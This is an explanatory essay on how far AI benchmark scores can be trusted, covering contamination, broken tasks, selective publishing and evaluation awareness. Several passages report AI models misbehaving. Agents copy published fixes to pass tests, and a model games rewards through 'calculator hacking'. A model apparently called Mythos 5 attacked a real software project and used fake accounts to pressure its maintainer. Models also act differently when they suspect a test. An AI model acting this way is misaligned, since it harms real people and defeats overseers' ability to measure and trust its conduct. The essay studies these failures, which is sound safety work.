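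*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) removed every task whose fix was probably in the model's training data. It counted a fix as probably included if the model seemed to know the project and the fix was still in the project's code when the training data ended. This left 149 or 174 of the 500 tasks, depending on the model. The scores of the ten best entries on the leaderboard in October 2025 fell by 5.2% to 11.8% of their original values. The top entry went from 78.8% to 74.7%.

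But the remaining tasks were also harder. Tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours made up 8% of the full benchmark and 14% of the supposedly clean part. Reweighting the top entry's results on the clean tasks to match the original mix of difficulty gives a score of about 77.6%, which shrinks the drop from 4.1 points to 1.2. The tenth entry's drop shrinks from 8.3 points to about 5.3. Wu and colleagues also found that the relative drop was 42.5% for a model from 2023 and only 5.2% for the best one in 2025. Newer models have presumably seen at least as much of the benchmark, but they can solve more of it without that help.

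Together, these estimates suggest that contamination added from a point or two to a dozen points to recent scores on SWE-bench Verified. That is enough to make a small lead meaningless, but far too little to explain the rise from 2% in 2023 to over 80%.

Developers can check for this more easily than outsiders, since they know what they trained on. *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes how the company handled three tests. Anthropic found some signs of memorisation on SWE-bench, so it removed suspicious tasks, using a range of thresholds for suspicion, and the model kept a substantial lead at every threshold. For a test of reading scientific charts, it wrote 100 new versions of the questions, and every model did slightly better on these than on the originals. For the third test, it had no good way to write equivalent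 questions, so it published no score. This is more careful than usual, though outsiders still have to trust the company's own filter.

Contamination also does less harm to a ranking if all the models have seen the same material. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four older benchmarks, and no model moved by more than three places. Those models date from around 2024 and earlier. However, one unusual model did about 16 points better on the original maths problems than the rewording could explain.

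### The replacement had similar faults

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor from Scale AI. The same probe had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Over eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

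In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one in its software environment, running tests and reading failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). In a separate review, five engineers each examined all 286 tasks, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). Both percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% from the earlier audit.

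Two of the four main faults were the same narrow and wide tests under new names. A third was a misleading description. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asks for a single space where the hidden test expects two, so a model fails by following the instructions. The fourth fault helps the model, because some tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so even careful reviewers disagree about how much a test should check. Passing a thorough set of tests also doesn't establish that a project's maintainers would accept the code.

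The audit leads to an odd piece of arithmetic. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and nothing else scores 70%. So at a score of 80.3%,

*points from broken tasks ≥ 80.3 − 70 = 10.3*

At least 7.7 points of the score came from broken tasks by the agents' count, and at least 14.4 by the engineers'. The true figure is probably higher, since the model is unlikely to have solved every sound task. Lenient tests could account for at most 9.4 points, so if the engineers are right, some of these passes have another explanation. The model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it. Broken tasks can therefore raise or lower a score, and a reader can't tell from the 30% figure which way to correct the total.

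The benchmark's makers also found faults in many of its tasks. Without their agreement, there would be reason to suspect the retraction, because OpenAI sells models that compete on this benchmark and, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, published the retraction in the same week as its GPT-5.6 Sol model. A team from Scale AI and Reflection AI reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, Dan and colleagues report. For 223 of these 480 tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for instance to stop them running thousands of unrelated tests. The other 257 make up 35% of the benchmark, close to what OpenAI's engineers had found.

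An agent can sometimes pass a task without solving it. If it has internet access, it can look up the published fix, and if it works on the same machine as the grader, it may be able to interfere with the grading. While repairing the benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the original fix from a website on 351 of the tasks it passed. With that site blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks, a loss equal to almost 16 points on the full benchmark. Unlike contamination, where the model remembers the answer from training, this copying happens during the test and is much easier to prevent. The repaired version cuts off the internet while the agent works and grades its patch on a clean copy of the project.

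Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June because some models had copied solutions. After it switched to a different test, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The two benchmarks also contain different tasks, so cheating may not explain the whole change, but a buyer who checked the index in May and again in July could have chosen a different product each time.

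Tests outside coding have faults too. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that checked 168 benchmarks for errors. It flagged major faults in 137 of 500 sampled questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, but in only 5 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Such flags need checking, since the engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro reviewed 200 flagged tasks and rejected the flag on 45. Even a few faulty questions matter when scores are near the maximum. GPT-6 Astra misses about seven questions on GPQA Diamond, and if the five flagged questions are faulty, they could account for most of those misses.

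### Publishing the best of many results

A score can be too high even when the test is sound and no model has seen it. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model that are all equally good, with a true success rate of 80%. It tests each one on 500 tasks, where the standard error is 1.8 points, and publishes the highest score. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the expected excess is

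*excess ≈ c × standard error*

where *c* depends only on the number of versions: 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and about 2 for 27. The best of ten will score about 2.8 points too high on average. If the versions all attempt the same tasks, they share some of their luck and the excess is smaller. With the 1.5-point spread between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified, it would be about 2.3 points.

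This can happen even when the developer is honest and believes it has picked its best version. Testing the chosen version again would remove most of the luck, but the developer would have to publish the second score, which will usually be lower.

The best-documented dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and a model with a 17-point lead over another wins about 52% of their contests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions there in private and published a score only for the one they released. It counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

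To see how much private testing could raise a score, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models ranked between them. They then submitted two versions of a larger model that they considered about equally promising. Those scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the scores give no evidence of a real difference. That is true, but such chance differences are also why the method works. If two identical models can score 17 points apart by chance, a company that may choose between them gets the higher score without improving the model. The operators' first public reply had stressed that the site publishes a score only for the version a company releases. Simon Willison,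 who writes about language models, was disappointed by that reply because it didn't address the paper's point.

LMArena's operators have the better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but elsewhere in the same paper they give about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, that corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points, which seems plausible for 3,000 votes. LMArena also argued that the excess fades as new people vote on the released model. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

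Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for a version that suits Arena voters particularly well. Companies with many models on the site also collect more of its users' questions, which they can train on. When Singh and colleagues made Arena data 70% of a model's extra training, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena's operators replied that this test uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the gain on the real site could be quite different. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

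On an ordinary benchmark such as SWE-bench, no new votes come in to correct an inflated score. If a developer publishes the best of ten scores, the inflated score stays in the table until somebody else runs the test.

### Repairing, renewing and hiding tests

The most direct remedy is to repair the faulty tasks. For SWE-Bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks, about two hours each. Their rule was to correct the instructions but leave the tests alone, since changing a test to match an instruction would change what the benchmark measures. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, then had to solve the task from the new text. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Before the repair, no system had solved 18 of them, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired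 benchmark, which is excellent evidence that the earlier failures came from the tasks but leaves almost no room to compare the strongest models. The fixes are also still public, and the researchers acknowledge that cutting off the internet doesn't stop a model from remembering them.

Benchmarks also need repeated repairs, because some faults appear only when a model is good enough to write a reasonable solution that the tests reject. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench treat their benchmark as software that needs regular updates. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how they combined task descriptions, records of earlier runs and users' complaints to find faults in version 2.0, and released the repairs as version 2.1. Older models then have to be tested again, as they do when the benchmark's memory limits change.

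Fresh tasks deal with contamination more reliably. Some benchmarks keep collecting bug reports from after a model's training data ended, so the model can't have seen the fixes. But new tasks are few, which makes the standard error large, and each batch may be easier or harder than the last. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of the 110 newer tasks that Chen and colleagues used, and nobody can say how much of that gap is due to familiarity and how much to difficulty. The tasks also stop being fresh with the next round of training. They still come from public projects, where programmers wrote the tests for their own purposes, so they can have the same narrow and wide tests as older tasks.

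OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. An author who knows that strangers will attempt the task can state every requirement and write tests that accept any correct solution. Writing tasks this way is expensive, and it doesn't guarantee that all the material is new to the models. *SWE Atlas* uses new task descriptions written by experts, but the underlying code was already public. The paper therefore compares the models' solutions with the originals and finds little overlap. It treats this as evidence against word-for-word copying, but not as proof that the models had never seen the code.

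Keeping the tasks private protects them for longer, but then outsiders can't check them. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro, a competitor could have audited SWE-bench Verified, and users could report faults in both, because the tasks were public. If Scale AI had kept SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks private, people might still be quoting 80.3% without knowing that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives the example of OpenAI's internal benchmark Expert-SWE. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for its predecessor, but gave no results for other companies' models and no details of how it had built or checked the tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail, including those for private benchmarks. He also criticises OpenAI for not publishing which tasks it had judged broken in its two audits of public benchmarks.

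Test questions are also hard to keep private. To test a commercial model, an independent organisation normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers. It can keep the answer key to itself, but it has to trust the developer not to collect the questions.

Some benchmark makers look for a compromise. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) uses tasks whose wording a web search won't find, then publishes them so that others can rerun and audit each one. This works well for existing models, but later ones may train on the published tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has 100 original tasks by expert programmers. It keeps 76 private and publishes 24, after a check for similarity with 93 public datasets. Outsiders can inspect the public tasks for faulty tests and get some idea of the quality of the rest. But they can't do much to confirm a score, because with only 24 tasks the standard error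 is 8 to 10 points for most models.

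## Does a model behave in a test as it does in use?

The benchmarks discussed so far mostly measure ability, for example whether a model can answer a chemistry question or repair a program. Developers and governments also test conduct, meaning whether a model will do something it can do but shouldn't, such as deceiving a user or breaking into a computer that isn't part of its task.

A conduct score is a good guide to how a model behaves in use only if the model acts the same way in the test. A model passes a conduct test by not doing something, and it might hold back only in the test, just as a driver who speeds when alone might keep to the limit with an examiner in the car. This is less of a problem for ability scores, because a model that can't repair a bug won't become able to because it is being tested. It could deliberately underperform, though, which would make its score too low.

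### Can models recognise a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions an early sign from 2024, when Claude 3 Opus reasoned, unprompted, about being tested during an information retrieval task. The next year, Needham and colleagues measured the ability more systematically in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from tests and which from real use.

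*EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that an earlier study's best result for telling tests from real use was an AUROC of 0.83, or 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* tested 12 models on newer material, including 13 benchmarks, and reports values above 0.75.

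These results show that models can usually recognise a test when asked, but not that they think about the possibility while working or act differently when they do. To find out, researchers search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but counts of such remarks are hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 report about Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model made about 30% more of these remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently.

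A model's internal activity can also show signs that it may be treating a prompt as a test, even when its written output doesn't mention one. Anthropic found such signs in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler version of this method, in which a basic classifier uses a model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones. The classifier had an AUROC above 0.7 on all six models. This shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it.

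The most direct way to check is to run the same scenario in more and less realistic versions and compare what the model does. But a realistic test can still miss some behavior. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models for sabotage, notes that its tests might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it predicts a high chance of success.

### An attack on a real software project

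In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In one run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. The test was meant to measure ability, but it also produced evidence about the model's conduct. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

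During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It may have attacked them only because it thought they weren't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident, as described in the institute's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a scaffold periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 corrections, such as that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the live internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, using a simulator to make up the replies to its commands so that nothing reached the outside world.

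With all 16 corrections in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. It still did so in 3 of 25 after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". The researchers also asked the model a direct question at the same point in the task. After about four corrections, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked just as often.

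Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured completing the task, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

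Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued the attack even in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Still, a tester who relied on the models' answers would have badly misjudged most of them.

To see whether the incident was a rare exception, the researchers wrote 100 new hacking scenarios, also fully simulated, in which a model could attack an outsider's software instead of its assigned target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider and, when it didn't, the main explanation it gave in its reasoning.

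| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
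| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it couldn't create an account or met some other obstacle. In the replays of the original incident, where the attack was already under way, it often carried on. Its 0% therefore partly reflects a lack of ability. A more capable model with the same tendencies could do much worse, and the newer OpenAI models in the table did.

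When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it rated the model's behaviour in its own tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. On the institute's scenarios, Mythos 5 was more than seven times as likely to attack as Opus 4.8. Some of the gap is an artefact, because Opus 4.8 wrote so much that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs. Anthropic's tests also covered many kinds of behaviour, and an average over all of them can easily hide a weakness that appears mainly when a model is stuck on a long hacking task.

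### Better behaviour or better recognition?

In the table, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 almost never attacked, which looks like good news about Anthropic's newer models. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports a similar result from Anthropic's separate replays, in which Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time.

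But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that the scenario was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered that it was a test of conduct 45% of the time, so a model may be able to recognise a test that it never mentions. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better training.

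A little arithmetic shows the problem. If *s* is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, then

*attack rate in the test = s × rate when suspicious + (1 − s) × rate when unsuspecting*

The test measures the left side, but people who use the model outside a test mostly need to know the last rate. Suppose a new model attacks in none of 300 runs and suspects a test in 270 of them. Only the other 30 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. A model that attacks 5% of the time when unsuspecting would still get through 30 runs without an attack about one time in five. A rate of 60% is practically impossible after 30 runs without an attack, so the new model would be better than Mythos 5, but nobody could call it safe. If it also had suspicions that it didn't write down, there might be no unsuspecting runs.

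Comparing runs in which a model identifies a scenario as a possible test with runs in which it doesn't won't settle the question either. The model may identify a scenario this way because it is extreme or badly written, and might have refused it anyway. A better experiment would give an old and a new model the same tasks in two versions that differ only in how much they look like a test. If the new model behaved just as well when neither its reasoning nor its internal activity showed any sign of recognising a test, better training would be the likely explanation. If its attack rate rose towards the old model's, that would mean it had mainly become better at recognising tests.

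The experiment also has to separate two kinds of suspicion, which can bias the measured attack rate in opposite directions. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may hold back, making the rate too low. The rate may be too high if the model thinks its surroundings are simulated and does things it wouldn't do to real people. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate might therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet, although the attacks were outside its instructions either way.

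Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating an attack as important evidence of a fault even if the model described its target as simulated, because models also describe real targets that way. In other incidents at Anthropic, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. OpenAI found that models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

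### How much does suspicion change behaviour?

Some evidence suggests that models that say they are being tested often behave much as they would have anyway. The best check is to suppress the suspicion inside the model and run the test again. In one such experiment, summarised by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic researchers weakened features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 connected with ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". The share of runs in which the model spoke of being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on which features were weakened. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%, so the model still behaved well in at least nine runs out of ten.

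The same summary reports that training OpenAI's o3 model not to scheme raised its spoken awareness from 2.3% to 4.5%. If only spoken awareness affects behavior, this increase can explain at most a few percentage points of any improvement.

A rise from 0% to 9% is still a big change for a safety test, since a developer might release a model with the first score and hold back one with the second. The rise is also an uncertain measure of the effect of test awareness. Some of the suspicion remained after the intervention, so the full effect could be larger. But weakening a model's sense that something is fake or suspicious may also make it less wary of harmful requests, in which case the rise would overstate the effect.

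Other evidence suggests the effect is stronger in some models. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts from the replays of the July incident and found that models that suspected a test of their conduct generally didn't attack. They think this partly explains Opus 5.5's clean record. OpenAI also accepts that test awareness has already influenced the results of conduct tests. According to Longterm Wiki, Apollo Research, an outside tester, found test awareness so strong in Opus 4.6 that it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment. The effect probably varies a lot between models and scenarios, so the small average for Sonnet 4.5 can't be used to correct another model's score.

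A critique of current alignment assessments, published by the safety research group Redwood Research, says this isn't critical yet, because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its author is unsure whether today's methods alone would reliably catch a misaligned model about a year later.

### Tests made from real conversations

If models notice that tests look artificial, testers can use real conversations instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast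 how often the new model will misbehave after release. It can later check the forecast against real traffic, which is unusual for a benchmark.

The new model judged these replays to be tests about as often as it did real conversations, and far less often than it did OpenAI's traditional tests. The method also picks up new faults. Williams and colleagues show that, before GPT-5.1's release, it would have revealed "calculator hacking", a way of gaming training rewards that was new in that model.

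For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real figures. They compared the replays with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered 13 kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of the change for 12 of them, and the older tests for 7. That is encouraging, but a difference of five cases in 13 could be due to chance.

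The replays did less well when compared with the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, and their average error was no lower. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories, so the assumption was often nearly right. Where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were more accurate in 8 of 11 categories. They seem most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

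The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where the replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, particularly in how tools worked. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect copy of the product would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

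Tools are also the main obstacle to using the method on agents. A replay can reuse a user's message, but if the new model runs a different command from the old one, the replay has to simulate the result, and the model may detect that it is fake. OpenAI has had promising results with simulated tools, even for agents working inside the company. But the main forecasts cover single replies in ChatGPT and leave out business customers, conversations with attached files and the coding agent Codex. Such a sample would be unlikely to include an attack like the one in July, which developed over many steps after other approaches had failed.

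Rare misbehaviour is also hard to detect. The study aimed to find new kinds that occur in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies, but a rarer kind could still do serious damage in a product with more than a billion users.

Outsiders can't normally repeat the test, because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The forecasts were weaker but still informative. The usual disadvantage of a public collection is that developers can train on it.

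OpenAI also builds tests from real failures. After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, the company stopped using it internally and turned the failures into tests. Improvements on those tests were followed by safer behaviour in real use. Most conduct scores lack this kind of evidence, but OpenAI could write these tests only after a model had misbehaved in real work.

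## What does real use add that a benchmark leaves out?

Conditions in real use differ from those in a benchmark, even for a model that behaves the same way in both. Benchmark builders simplify the work so that they can score it cheaply and give every model the same task. The table lists the main simplifications and what replaces them in real use.

| | In a typical benchmark | In use |
|---|---|---|
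| Instructions | Complete, and clear to a stranger | Brief, and full of things that only colleagues know |
| Materials | All in one place | Spread over several systems, some of them off limits |
| Attempts | One, without feedback | Several, with questions and corrections |
| Grading | Automatic and immediate | By whoever notices a fault, perhaps months later |
| Cost of an error | One lost point | Anything from a minute's annoyance to a lawsuit |
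| Other people | None, or a simulated customer | Customers, colleagues and sometimes an opponent |

Benchmarks made from real work simplify it too. SWE-bench contains only bugs that somebody has already fixed. Programmers also get bug reports that nobody can reproduce and requests that they shouldn't carry out, and recognising these is part of their skill.

Tests of office work usually leave out permissions. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) reports that most benchmarks for businesses test a single agent with broad access to tools. Its own test divides the work among 11 agents in six simulated departments, each with limited access, and has agents rule on requests according to company policy. Current models had trouble delegating work and passing on the information the next agent needed. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025)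 reviewed 84 papers and found that evaluations concentrate on technical performance and neglect whether people trust a system and can fit it into their work.

### Differences that help the model

Real use is easier than a test in some ways, because a person can reply to the model or fix its work. GPT-5 ended some of METR's test runs by offering further help, which a user at work would have accepted. A patch that fixes a bug but breaks one existing feature fails on SWE-bench, while a programmer might repair it in a minute and still find it useful.

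In real use, people can ask for another attempt, which helps an inconsistent model such as Kimi-K3 if somebody can recognise a correct result. Models can also have better tools at work than in a benchmark. For example, copying a published fix from the internet counts as cheating on SWE-Bench Pro, but an employer would welcome it if the licence allows it.

Users also choose which tasks to hand over. A lawyer who finds that a model summarises contracts well but invents court cases will give it only contracts to summarise, so its success rate in that office may be well above its score on a general law benchmark.

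### One average, two different firms

A model can be excellent at one kind of task and poor at another that looks similar. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models what this unevenness means for organisations that choose a system by its benchmark score. A benchmark has one mix of tasks, and each organisation has its own. If the organisation mostly needs the tasks that the system handles worst, the system will do worse there than on the benchmark. In its simplest form, the calculation is a weighted average:

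*score in use = the sum, over all types of task, of (share of the work × score on that type)*

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of three types of task. Model A scores 95%, 90% and 55% on them, and model B scores 80% on each, so both average 80%. At one firm, the first type makes up 10% of the work, the second 20% and the third 70%.

*A: 0.10 × 95 + 0.20 × 90 + 0.70 × 55 = 66*

*B: 0.10 × 80 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.70 × 80 = 80*

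The published averages are the same, but B is 14 points better for this firm. For a firm with the opposite mix (70%, 20% and 10%), A would score 90 and B would still score 80. If the first two types are equally common, A is the better choice as long as the third type makes up less than a third of the work.

The mix also affects which improvements are worth paying for. Raising A's score on the third type from 55% to 65% would add only 3.3 points to its benchmark average, but 7 points to its results at the first firm. Gans therefore advises organisations to consider auditing their own mix of tasks before choosing a system, and wants providers to publish scores by category so that buyers can reweight them. This is sound advice, though category scores are less precise than the total. On a test of 198 questions in three equal groups, a score of 55% in one group has a standard error of 6 points.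 The categories must also resemble the firm's work, and "software engineering" or "law" may be too broad.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a reason to expect that users will meet a model's weak spots more often than a simple average implies. The paper places all possible tasks along a line. The model knows the right answer at scattered points and has to estimate the answers in between, so its expected error grows with the distance to the nearest known points. For a task in a gap between two of them,

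*expected squared error = (distance to the left point × distance to the right point) ÷ length of the gap*

The error is therefore zero at the known points and largest in the middle of a long gap. Gans compares the points to the pylons of a bridge. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But a walker spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In the full model, where the known points fall at random, the average gap that a user lands in is twice as long as the average gap overall.

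Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker would still cover 80% of the distance on the long ones. Gans uses this to explain how models can keep improving while their failures still surprise people.

The paradox applies to a benchmark that counts every gap equally, for instance by asking the same number of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. A benchmark that sampled tasks as often as users meet them would already include the long gaps in the right proportion. Gans offers a theory rather than measurements, so his work doesn't show whether real firms mostly need what models do badly. The opposite is quite possible, since people tend to use a tool where it works.

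### When errors cost more than successes earn

The weighted average still treats an error as nothing worse than a missed success. Suppose each success earns a firm 1 unit and each undetected error costs it *c* units. The firm breaks even when the gains and losses are equal, which happens at

*break-even accuracy = c ÷ (1 + c)*

If an undetected error costs five times what a success earns, a model needs 83.3% accuracy (5 ÷ 6) to break even. If an error costs 20 times what a success earns, the model needs 95.2%. A model that scores 80% could therefore be very profitable for drafting advertisements but cause heavy losses if used to file tax returns, where errors cost more.

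If each error costs five units, the firm in the example would lose money by letting either model do every task. The table shows the results for 100 tasks, with those the staff do themselves counted as zero. The reviewer in the last row costs 0.2 units per task and catches 90% of the errors, and a caught error costs nothing beyond the review.

| Use of the model | Successes | Undetected errors | Net gain |
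|---|---|---|---|
| A does all the tasks | 66 | 34 | −104 |
| B does all the tasks | 80 | 20 | −20 |
| A does only the first two types | 27.5 | 2.5 | +15 |
| B does all the tasks, with a reviewer | 80 | 2 | +50 |

Model A was the worse choice for this firm by a wide margin, but it becomes profitable when the firm uses it only where it is reliable. Gans's theory also implies that users who can tell where a model is reliable may benefit from one they would be right to reject if they had to use it blindly. Learning where a model is reliable from experience can be slow if there are many kinds of task.

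The reviewer makes an even bigger difference, although the assumptions about review are generous. Checking a legal argument can take nearly as long as writing one, and people who have seen 50 correct answers in a row may stop reading carefully. If the reviewer caught only half of B's errors, the net gain would fall from 50 to 10.

### Twenty steps in a row

Many benchmark tasks are short, while a job at work may consist of many steps that all have to go right. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

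*0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36*

So a model that looks excellent on single steps would complete the whole job about a third of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the model would need 99.5% accuracy on each step.

Steps in real work are rarely independent, which weakens the common argument from this calculation that agents can't do long jobs. An agent that misunderstands the brief, for example, may get every step wrong. If that happens in 5% of jobs and nothing else goes wrong, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole job. If instead every 20-step job goes wrong at exactly one step, and each step is equally likely to be the one, each step still succeeds 95% of the time but no job succeeds. A success rate per step is therefore little use for predicting how a long job will go without some idea of how the failures cluster.

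The calculation also assumes that an error is final, but agents can run a program, see it crash and fix it. If an agent notices and corrects four out of five of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. The formula also assumes the same success rate at every step, but later steps may be harder because the agent has a longer record of earlier work to keep track of.

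The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The models couldn't do some tasks that take a professional little time, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Within one field, longer tasks may still be harder for models, and METR's time horizons rely on this being true for software tasks.

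### A company network with nobody on guard

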